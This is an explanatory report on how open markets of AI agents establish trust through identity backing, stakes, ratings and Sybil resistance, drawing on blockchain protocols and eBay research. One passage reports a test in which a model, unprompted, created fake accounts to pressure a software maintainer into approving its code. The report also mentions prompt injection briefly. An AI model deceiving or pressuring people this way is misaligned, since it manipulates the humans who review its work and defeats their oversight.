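# Reputation and Trust Mechanisms in Open Markets of AI Agents

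## What buyers of agent services cannot see

In an open agent market, software agents hire and pay one another, and anyone may join without approval from a central authority. An agent here is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, including payments, without a human approving each one. The agent that pays is the buyer, and the agent that sells is the provider. Each agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and gains from what it does. Providers sell live web data, computing power, answers from more capable models and security checks on code, and some newer marketplaces let them take on whole jobs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described this trade as a new economic layer that runs at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight.

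A firm that deploys only its own agents knows where each one came from, and firms that share a framework can hold one another to its terms. A buyer in an open market has neither assurance and, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), can only infer an agent's trustworthiness from its behaviour, which is easy to manipulate.

Suppose a small company's agent needs a broken payment page repaired. It agrees to pay $200 to a coding agent it has never dealt with, whose operator it cannot identify. The coding agent has to read the company's code and run programs on its servers. If the repair is bad, or if the provider misuses its access, the company could lose $2,000 on top of the fee. The company's agent also buys an exchange rate from another unfamiliar provider for $0.01. If the rate is wrong, the company usually loses little more than the price of asking again.

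The buyer cannot see who operates the coding agent, how good it is at this kind of repair, how much effort will go into the job, or which software will run once the two sides have agreed. In an open market, one party may secretly control many accounts, which security researchers call Sybil identities. A provider can also advertise an expensive model and serve a cheap one, or swap the model overnight and keep the old model's record.

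### What hidden information does to a market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse it and leave the market, which lowers the average quality and, in turn, the price. Economists call this adverse selection.

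The coding job shows how little it takes. Assume that good work is worth $300 to the buyer, that a careful provider spends $150 on doing it, and that a bad provider delivers nothing usable and causes the full $2,000 of damage. If a fraction *p* of providers are bad, the most that a buyer can pay without expecting to lose money is

300(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p* = 300 − 2,300*p* dollars.

At $200, the job is worth buying only if fewer than about 4.3% of providers are bad. If 10% are bad, the most a buyer will pay is $70. Careful providers cannot work for that, so they leave, and the share of bad ones rises. Once more than about 6.5% of providers are bad, no price suits both the buyer and a careful provider.

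A buyer can tolerate a much larger share of bad providers for the lookup. If a correct exchange rate is worth two cents and a wrong one costs two cents to fix, the lookup is worth buying at one cent as long as fewer than a quarter of providers are bad. The two cases differ in the ratio of possible damage to price, and a low price does not guarantee a low ratio. An exchange rate used directly in a large transfer has a high ratio, like the coding job, however little it cost.

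Even a buyer who chooses a capable provider cannot see how much effort it puts in. Moral hazard arises when one party acts for another, works out of sight and bears only part of the loss if the work is bad. For a software provider, effort mostly means spending money on a better model, more working time or a second run of the tests. The operator keeps whatever it saves by doing less, while the buyer bears the $2,000 risk. Delegation also rarely stops at one step. The coding agent may itself rely on a model company, a data seller, a wallet operator or another agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the problem of monitoring one agent then becomes a problem of monitoring the whole chain.

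A language-model agent can do harm that its operator never intended, so better incentives would not remove all of the danger. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that an agent may state falsehoods with confidence, drift towards whatever the other party seems to want, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text it reads (prompt injection). A provider with an honest operator and a spotless record could still leak the company's passwords because of a malicious comment hidden in a file.

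Code is also hard to judge on delivery. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using them. Repairs are a standard example. The repaired payment page may load and pass every test while a flaw that exposes card numbers goes unnoticed for a year. If the buyer rates the work on delivery day, the rating reflects only that the page loaded. The exchange rate is easier to check because the agent can buy it from three sources for three cents and compare the results, provided the three do not belong to one operator.

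### One purchase through the protocols

Four technical standards cover most of what happens between the company's agent and the coding agent. A2A carries messages, MCP connects agents to tools, x402 handles payments, and ERC-8004 is supposed to help strangers decide whether to deal with each other.

The last two run on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read, with the same record kept on many computers. An address is an account on that ledger, and anyone can create one without giving a name. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that keeps records or holds money and runs exactly as written. Adding an entry costs a transaction fee. Figures in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put that fee at about a quarter of a cent per agent payment on Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto exchange Coinbase.

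A buyer begins by searching for an agent. ERC-8004, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, defines three registries, public lists that smart contracts maintain. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with the agent's description, contact points and payment details. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each entry is a token its owner can transfer, so an agent can change owners while keeping its number. The registry ties the file to the entry but, as Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges, cannot guarantee that the advertised skills work or are harmless.

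The file leads to the coding agent's AgentCard, a short machine-readable profile of its identity and skills. AgentCards are part of A2A (Agent2Agent), a Google protocol that the two agents use to exchange messages and track the task from request to completion. A2A secures the channel between them but does not check whether the card is true.

To do the repair, the coding agent must be able to read and edit files and run tests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a server offers such tools to an agent. The $2,000 risk begins as soon as the company buying the repair gives the provider access to its code this way, because the tools determine how much damage the agent can do.

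The buyer's agent pays for the lookup in the same web exchange that delivers the data. It requests the exchange rate, and the server replies with a price and the web's long-dormant status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, writes the transfer to the ledger and pays the transaction fee, and the server releases the data. The money is nearly always USDC, a digital token whose issuer pegs it to the dollar. The ledger records that one address paid another, but not whether the answer was right.

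A buyer who paid $200 in the same way before any work existed would have nothing to withhold. Escrow solves this by having a third party or a smart contract hold the payment until the buyer accepts the work or a dispute ends. A separate standard, ERC-8183, covers such jobs. The exchange OKX made the same distinction when it opened an agent marketplace in June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), complex work there uses escrow contracts and standardised services use instant pay-per-call.

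After a job, the buyer may post feedback to ERC-8004's reputation registry: a positive or negative number, tags that name what it measures, and a link to a longer file that can include proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's own controllers, and a buyer can revoke a rating but not erase it. Even so, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot yet serve as a signal of trust. Independent checkers can also record a verdict in a separate validation registry, for instance after rerunning the job with their own money at risk. This is the part of the design that suits a $200 repair with $2,000 at stake, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026.

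### How large the market is

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66.1 million x402 payments made across 16 blockchains from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers and totaled $6.1 million, with a median payment of $0.01. Providers took in about $121 each on average, less than the price of one coding repair.

Counts over longer periods are larger. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis found more than 138 million cumulative payments on Base alone by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counts 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total. So small purchases like the one-cent lookup are typical on these payment systems, and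 coding jobs are rare.

Much of this activity may not be trade. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's cluster of linked addresses. In 21% of payments the money provably did not, because an address paid itself or the money circled in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked cluster, which could mean deliberate inflation or a platform's internal bookkeeping. The value of independent trade lies between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured.

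Hodge estimated how much of the money came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents. The test may undercount agents because it treats an address that keeps paying one fixed price as a script, and many agents may pay that way.

The ledger shows addresses but not their owners, so a provider can inflate its payment count by paying itself and look busy to buyers. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees, which facilitators would pay. Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services also misleads buyers. In June 2026 it advertised 25,163 offers on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

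### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong sort the available safeguards into six categories by what the buyer relies on. One is stake, which is money that a provider deposits and loses some or all of if someone finds that it cheated. This loss is called slashing. Another is proof, which includes hardware attestation, a signed statement from a secure chip about which program it ran. The table applies all six categories to the coding job.

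| Ground | What the buyer relies on | In the $200 coding job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The provider's own description | An AgentCard that lists payment-page repairs | Nobody verifies it |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | A security auditor's certificate | Lags behind behaviour; only as good as its issuer |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier buyers | Ratings for past repairs | Fake accounts, collusion, no history for newcomers |
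| Stake | A deposit at risk | A bond that pays out if the repair does damage | Needs reliable detection of fault; fails when cheating pays more than the deposit |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | An attestation of the program that ran | Expensive; a flawed program can run exactly as attested |
| Constraint | Limits on what the provider can do | A copy of one folder, no live passwords | Hampers the work; sandboxes can leak |

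Different grounds for trust address different things the buyer cannot see. A credential can help to establish who operates the coding agent, ratings give evidence of its skill, a deposit gives its operator a reason to make an effort, and an attestation identifies the software. An unsupported claim is not enough for any of these purposes. Constraining the agent tells the buyer nothing more about it, but limits the harm that could result from what the buyer doesn't know.

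Hu and Rong argue that no single basis for trust is enough, and they propose four tiers of checks that grow stricter with the possible harm. T0 covers read-only queries, such as looking up an exchange rate, where claims and any available credentials are enough. T1 allows small, reversible payments with signed instructions and modest bonds. T2 covers actions with material consequences and requires proofs or several independent validators, plus a stake sized to the worst-case loss. T3 adds human approval and institutional liability for critical systems. At the upper tiers, reputation may be used to rank candidates but never to replace proof. This ordering is a judgement based on comparing the designs' assumptions and weak points, and Hu and Rong did not measure any market in operation.

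The coding job would belong in T1 if judged by its fee, but it belongs in T2 because of the damage it could do. Xiong and colleagues could not find the validators that a T2 job might use. A cheaper option is for the company to hand over a copy of the payment page's code without passwords and inspect the result before putting it online. Its exposure, the most it can lose to dishonest providers at a given time, then falls towards the $200 fee. A well-hidden flaw would survive the inspection, so constraint alone is not enough for credence work.

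Some safeguards cost too much to use on the cheapest jobs. Ramji and colleagues cite a minimum of $1.00 for an independent evaluator, the person or program that decides whether the work met its terms. That is 0.5% of the $200 coding fee but 100 times the $0.01 price of the lookup.

Ratings are practical for both kinds of purchase, so designers may be tempted to pool them. On OKX's marketplace, each agent has one lasting identity that builds reputation from all its work, from micropayments to escrow projects. The Block reports that OKX presents this as an advantage. Hu and Rong describe an attack called "reputation milking", in which a provider behaves well while little is at stake, then cheats when cheating is profitable. For example, a provider could answer 1,000 one-cent lookups correctly, earning $10, and use that record to win a repair job that gives it access worth exploiting. Hu and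 Rong recommend keeping reputation specific to a type of task where possible.

Separate records for lookups and repairs would still be tied to an identity, as credentials are. An operator that can drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new address escapes that record, a move known as whitewashing. Hu and Rong therefore treat verifiable identity as a precondition for tracing and remedying harm, but deny that it shows anyone is trustworthy.

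## Tying an agent to someone accountable

Besides whitewashing its record, an operator that can create new identities for free can praise itself from other accounts, cast several votes on a panel that settles disputes, and continue under another name after forfeiting a deposit. Ratings, dispute panels and deposits therefore work less well the easier and cheaper it is to create a new identity.

When identities are easy to create, one dishonest operator can also worsen the mix of providers enough to close the market. Suppose 200 careful repairers and one cheat offer to fix payment pages, and a buyer picks among them at random. One bad provider in 201 is about 0.5%, far below the 4.3% at which the $200 job stops being worth buying. If the cheat opens ten accounts, 10 of 210 identities are bad, or 4.8%, and the buyer should no longer pay $200. With fourteen accounts the share passes 6.5%, and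 no price suits both the buyer and a careful provider.

### Telling one party from many

A buyer who compares three exchange rates needs them to come from separate sellers, but one seller could run three accounts. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which spread copies of a file across strangers' computers so that no single bad machine can destroy it. Without a trusted authority, two strangers can directly show that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone.

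A network could, for instance, send every account a computing puzzle that keeps a small machine fully busy. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 1,000 puzzles and hold 1,000 identities. An attacker can also solve the puzzles one after another and add identities without limit unless the network tests every account at the same moment, which a market that agents join at all hours cannot do.

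Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker with five accounts can admit as many more as it likes. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one small computer can present a different identity to each group of five. With 1,000 honest members, it can get 200 identities accepted.

Douceur concluded that large networks need an authority to certify identities, and that many already rely on one without acknowledging it. For example, a system that recognises computers by their domain names depends on ICANN, which coordinates those names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, and find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

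Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the researcher Judith Donath that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI agents now do much of that work. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into approving its code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the maintainer refused, and nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone.

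Fake accounts seem to be common in agent registries too. An agent's owner can get around ERC-8004's ban on self-rating by funding a new account and rating the agent from it. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as belonging to groups that share a source of funds. Some of these reviewers may be separate parties, since a company might fund its customers' first transactions.

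The number of registered agents is also a poor guide to how many sellers exist. The three chains held 173,473 registrations by mid-May 2026, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. Nearly half of the Ethereum registrations came in batches of up to 182 per transaction. Bulk registration can be innocent, though. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

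### Why honest newcomers pay dues

Buyers who know that a cheat can return under a new name have reason to distrust every newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss this distrust causes. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name. In each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

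When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, which makes honesty the better strategy. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can restore honesty by treating newcomers worse, so that newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some fraction *q* of the time. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues".

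The fraction has to be high enough to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. A cheat is still in the market next period with probability 1 − α, now as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α it meets an established player and, when dues are payable, does 2 worse than it would have done under its old name. With probability α it meets another newcomer and does 1 worse, because it can no longer collect dues. Cheating stops paying when

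*q*(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, which means *q* ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. An honest newcomer can expect to earn about −0.05 in its first period, compared with 1 if names were permanent. The group as a whole loses only about 5% of what full cooperation would produce, but the loss falls first on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

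If players instead trusted newcomers until somebody cheated and then distrusted everyone, one vandal or one honest mistake would end cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than dues. Starting newcomers on small jobs does somewhat worse than dues, because it reduces trade and established players don't gain what newcomers give up.

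On a $200 job, a repairer who spends $150 on the work makes $50, while a cheat who skips the work keeps the $150 as well. To cancel the gain from one skipped job, dues would have to be $150, which is an honest newcomer's entire profit from its first three jobs. A provider planning a larger theft, or about to leave the market anyway, would need a stronger deterrent.

### Seven ways to back an identity

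Markets can back an identity with something harder to replace than a name. The table runs from the weakest backing to the strongest.

| Backing | What it proves | Cost of another | How a cheat evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The same key signed each message | Nothing | Makes a new key |
| Web domain | The seller controls a web address | Around $10 a year | Registers another domain |
| Signed agent card | The key's holder wrote this description, and nobody has altered it | Nothing beyond the key or domain | Signs a new card |
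| Entry fee | Somebody paid | The fee | Pays again when a fraud earns more |
| Issuer's credential | An issuer vouches for a stated fact | The issuer's charge and the wait | Finds a lax issuer or steals a credential |
| Proof of personhood | A living person holds only one identity in the system | Another person's cooperation | Rents other people's identities |
| Verified legal operator | A named person or registered firm answers for the agent | A new company or a willing front | Uses a shell company or a paid front |

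A key, a domain or a signed card lets a buyer recognise a seller it has met before, but none of them shows that two sellers are different parties. The link between these identifiers can also go unchecked. The first version of ERC-8004, from August 2025, required each agent to publish its card at a web domain, but Ethereum did not verify that the domain in the registry matched the one on the card, so users had to check this themselves.

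An entry fee turns dues into a fixed price, and nobody has to judge whether a player cheated. But the same fee burdens some players more than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a fee hurts rich players a hundredth as much as poor ones. To cancel a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating once, the fee must be at least 100, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in its whole time in the market. A $150 fee might deter a dishonest repairer from skipping one job, but it would exceed the $121 that the average x402 provider took in over five months, so sellers of one-cent data would stay away.

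With a credential, an issuer checks a fact about the seller once and signs a statement that any buyer can verify. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for corporations run by AI agents, would have buyers do this the way browsers check websites, by following a chain of signed certificates back to an authority they already trust. Each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds by the paper's estimate, which is fast enough for many one-cent lookups. Much of the infrastructure the proposal needs does not exist yet.

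Credentials can also limit each person to one identity without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers and explained them with an envelope and carbon paper. An applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet. The applicant can now prove that the issuer approved the pseudonym, even though the issuer never saw it. Cryptographic signatures can do the same electronically.

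The issuer still has to know that each applicant is a different person. In 2008 Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each person who attends in person receives one online identity. If all the parties happen at once, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests. Such proofs of personhood don't reveal who the person is or how many agents they run. A cheat can also pay others to attend.

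To sue over a $2,000 loss, a buyer needs a legal name, or at least a way to obtain one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that splits this information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and keeps the record linking that person to a reference code. A second agency keeps the record linking the code to the person's agents. Neither agency alone can connect an agent to a name. For companies, the identity check uses the state's business register.

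The Chinese system verifies each person once and then lets them register more agents without another identity check, which makes it easier for them to act as a front for agents that someone else controls. Registration is also voluntary. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) has a similar aim but uses a cryptographic proof that the operator passed an identity check, and it records in smart contracts which agents belong to that operator. With either design, the company gets its $2,000 back only if someone discloses the operator's name and the operator has the money to pay.

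### What can change behind the name

An agent's operator can replace the model or rewrite the instructions between two purchases while the key, the card and the legal owner stay the same, whereas a person keeps much of their skill and character from one job to the next. A developer raised this problem on Ethereum's forum, objecting that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 makes the underlying model part of the agent's signature.

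In May 2026 another developer, Tiago Merlini Ferrão, proposed on Ethereum's forum that agents keep a public log that records a hash of their declared settings with each action. The hash is a short code that changes if the settings do. It would cover the model and its provider but not the agent's instructions, so rewriting the prompt would not change it. The operator also writes the log, and Merlini Ferrão concedes that an agent could log correct hashes for some actions while leaving other actions out. Establishing which model actually ran takes stronger evidence, such as hardware attestation.

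An operator can also sell an ERC-8004 identity, and the new owner keeps its ratings and can change the agent's name and services. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), documentation from a blockchain infrastructure company, explains that the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because honest owners sometimes need to hand agents over, such as when one company buys another. The contract does clear the agent's signing address on transfer, so the new owner must authorise a new one. The transfer stays visible on the ledger.

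A cautious buyer could therefore ignore ratings from before the last transfer. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* makes this harder because it lets the owner of one token control an ERC-8004 identity bound to that token. Selling the token transfers control without changing the ERC-8004 ownership record, so a buyer who checks only that record would miss the sale. An owner can also hand over its private keys or sell the company that holds them, and neither deal needs to appear in the registry.

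Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which more skilled sellers may sell their names to less skilled ones. This trade weakens reputation as a sign of skill without destroying it. But someone planning to misuse access to a company's server would value a purchased record of honest repairs because it would let them skip earning trust as a newcomer.

### Who identifies whom

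Some financial and security firms now offer "know your agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a way to establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. It treats reliability as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, a coding agent could pass the check and still be bad at repairing payment pages.

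The large card networks apply similar checks mainly to buyers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant confirm that a shopping agent is recognised and not a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and ties their payments to a cardholder's consent. ERC-8226, a draft standard on Ethereum's forum, would likewise record how much an agent may spend on behalf of a verified person or firm, and for how long.

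These programmes help a seller check that an agent is genuine and that its payment will stand. In the coding job, the provider could use them to confirm that the company's agent may spend $200, but the company would learn nothing about the provider. Card networks can concentrate on the buyer's agent because a bank or payment firm has normally vetted the merchant before letting it accept cards. A provider that takes x402 payments at a blockchain address may not have been vetted at all. The same kind of credential would also work for providers if buyers demanded it.

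### Open entry or verified owners

Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis wrote the first version of ERC-8004 to let agents find and hire one another without prior trust. The standard gives each agent an identifier that Ethereum describes as portable and "censorship-resistant", meaning that no gatekeeper can withhold it. According to the standard, Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. It leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

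*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal, takes the opposite position. It would admit an agent only after its key was bound to its owner's verified legal identity in a central directory, and the same rule would apply to agents created by other agents. If an agent breached trust, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and examine its past transactions. The proposal aims to contain groups of agents that together become dangerously capable, as well as preventing bad repairs, so a single unregistered agent matters more than it would to someone buying exchange rates.

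Douceur's result supports the DeepMind side on one point, because an open registry cannot by itself limit how many identities a party holds. But a central directory lets whoever runs it exclude sellers, and the directory becomes a target for anyone who wants to know who owns which agent. Verified ownership also deters only operators that a court can reach.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes keeping entry open by limiting how much buyers can lose. It caps the total trust that honest agents extend to any group of accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by adding fake accounts to the group. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet would presumably also start with very little trust, which is another form of dues.

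Buyers could also make verification compulsory in practice, even if anyone can still register. In Friedman and Resnick's model, once players can choose a permanent identifier, other players treat anyone without one as a likely cheat, and eventually nobody uses an ordinary name. The same could happen to coding agents if buyers insisted on a verified operator for any job that puts $2,000 at risk. Honest sellers who could not get a credential, perhaps because no issuer serves their country, would then be unable to find work even though they could register.

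## Collecting ratings that carry information

When an identity is hard to replace, ratings can stay attached to it, but that doesn't make them informative. Most of what we know about collecting informative ratings comes from human marketplaces, especially eBay. For years, the buyer and seller in each eBay sale could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and the site showed each member's positive ratings minus their negative ones.

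Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much a good score helps a seller. A postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 opened seven new accounts and listed matching pairs of lots, with one lot from each pair randomly assigned to the established account and the other to a new one. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, though the margin of error extends down to zero. The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established account and 56% of those listed under the new ones. No bidder seems to have noticed that one dealer ran all eight accounts.

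An 8.1% premium on the $200 repair would be about $16. A repairer who skips the work on one job keeps an extra $150, slightly more than the premium from nine later jobs. A good reputation may therefore be valuable and still not outweigh the gain from cheating. Postcard buyers risked little beyond the price of the lot, though, and a buyer with $2,000 at stake ought to pay more for a good reputation.

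### How much a short record proves

A plain percentage puts a provider with 10 good jobs out of 10 ahead of one with 95 out of 100. The beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, reverses that order. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any jobs the buyer considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the buyer weights each possible rate *p* by *p*^*s*(1 − *p*)^*f*, the chance that it would have produced this record. The average of the weighted rates is the score:

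(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so ten successes in ten jobs give a score of 11/12, or 0.917, and 95 in 100 give 96/102, or 0.941. This addition affects the score a lot after three jobs but very little after 300.

With the running case's assumed values, the repair is worth $200 only if the chance of good work exceeds 22/23 (about 0.957), while the threshold for the lookup is 0.75.

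| Record | Score | Repair at $200 | Lookup at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.500 | No | No |
| 3 of 3 | 0.800 | No | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 0.917 | No | Yes |
| 95 of 100 | 0.941 | No | Yes |
| 22 of 22 | 0.958 | Yes | Yes |

A provider therefore needs 22 repairs without a failure before a buyer with this prior should hire it at full price, and it has to find those jobs first. The uniform prior is harsh because under it a newcomer has only a 50% chance of doing good work. If past newcomers to a market did good work 19 times in 20, the buyer could start the count at 19 successes and one failure, and four jobs without a failure would be enough. Starting with this higher count is only safe if cheats cannot enter in large numbers under new names and lower the average for newcomers.

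eBay records support the idea that one failure means more in a short history. Resnick and colleagues looked at one day's sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Of those with no earlier complaint, 0.71% drew a neutral or negative rating on the next sale, compared with 2.5% of those with exactly one. Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one earlier complaint made no detectable difference.

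Human buyers did not seem to use this information. The researchers bought items from three of the dealer's new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, then sold 35 more matched pairs. Buyers paid the accounts with complaints as much as those without, though 35 pairs could miss a small effect. An agent should do better than a person here because it can apply the formula every time.

The formula assumes that every rating is honest and that the provider's success rate is constant. Most of the designer's work is making those assumptions closer to true.

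### Who may rate

When eBay launched its feedback system in 1996, any member could comment on any other. By 2000, it accepted feedback only on actual transactions (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, *Engineering Trust*, 2012).

Hotel reviews show how accepting ratings only from customers can prevent fakes. Expedia took reviews only from people who had booked through it, while TripAdvisor took them from anyone. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared the same hotels on the two sites. They expected more faking from independent hotels with small owners, who keep all the gain and have no chain's reputation to damage. Those hotels did have relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels near them had relatively more one- and two-star reviews there. They estimated about seven extra fake positive reviews for such a hotel and six extra fake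 negative reviews for its neighbour. The method measures only differences between the sites, so it misses any faking common to both.

ERC-8004's reputation registry is closer to TripAdvisor, because proof of payment is optional. Requiring it would help only partly, because sellers can pay reviewers back for real purchases. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund. Ratings and sales rose for roughly a month. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average.

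An Amazon seller who wanted a fake review had to find a stranger, pay for shipping and give away a product. The operator of a lookup service can pay itself a penny from another account and lose only the transaction fee, about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, a thousand ratings with genuine proof of payment would cost about $2.50. Faking a $200 repair costs no more than faking a lookup, unless the marketplace takes a commission.

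Written comments used to offer some protection against fake ratings, since inventing hundreds of plausible ones took time. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as good as guessing, and language models given the same task did no better. So a buyer's agent probably cannot filter out fakes by reading them. Reading them is also risky, because a review is text from a stranger and may contain a prompt injection.

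The designer also has to decide what a rating is about. eBay added together the ratings a member received as a buyer and as a seller. In a 2004 version of their study of seller histories, Cabral and Hortacsu described sellers "buying a reputation" by making purchases and collecting praise for them. Paying promptly for a few trinkets is almost no evidence that someone will ship a laptop. In an agent market, a coding agent could build a spotless record by buying one-cent data services, so the market should keep ratings earned by buying separate from ratings earned by selling.

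### When the other side sees the rating

Bolton and colleagues studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers could rate each other and each rating appeared immediately. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. Both left feedback in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Sellers tended to wait for the buyer to rate first, and they left feedback 87% of the time once the buyer had. When both sides complained, the seller complained second in more than 85% of cases, typically within a day of the buyer.

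Sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly, and the threat of retaliation mattered more than the retaliation itself. Retaliatory ratings made up under 1.2% of the cases in which both sides gave feedback, but they gave unhappy buyers a reason not to leave negative ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of sales, far more than the ratings showed.

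One remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted or a deadline passes. Rent A Coder, a site where people hired programmers, did this in May 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. However, average scores hardly moved, and programmers received fewer ratings. Another remedy is to give buyers an extra rating that sellers cannot answer.

To compare the two, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students trade in a laboratory for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a good and the seller then chose its quality, from 0 to 100%. Under open ratings, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding the one-sided rating raised that by 27%. Hiding both ratings raised it by 16%, which could have been chance, and reduced the share of buyers who rated from 80% to 68%. Both alternatives made scores more informative. A seller with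 a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under open ratings and about an 80% chance under each alternative.

eBay introduced the one-sided version in spring 2007. Buyers could rate sellers from one to five on four points, such as the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages. When a buyer complained openly, the seller hit back 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed rating but left a positive public one, the figure was 0.4%. About 15% of the most dissatisfied buyers did exactly that, hiding a bad private rating behind a good public one.

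In 2008 eBay also made it less risky for buyers to complain in public. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that poorly rated sellers tended to earn better ratings afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. Saeedi found that overall marketplace quality improved after eBay acted against retaliation. Candid ratings seem to have changed sellers' behavior as well as buyers' choices.

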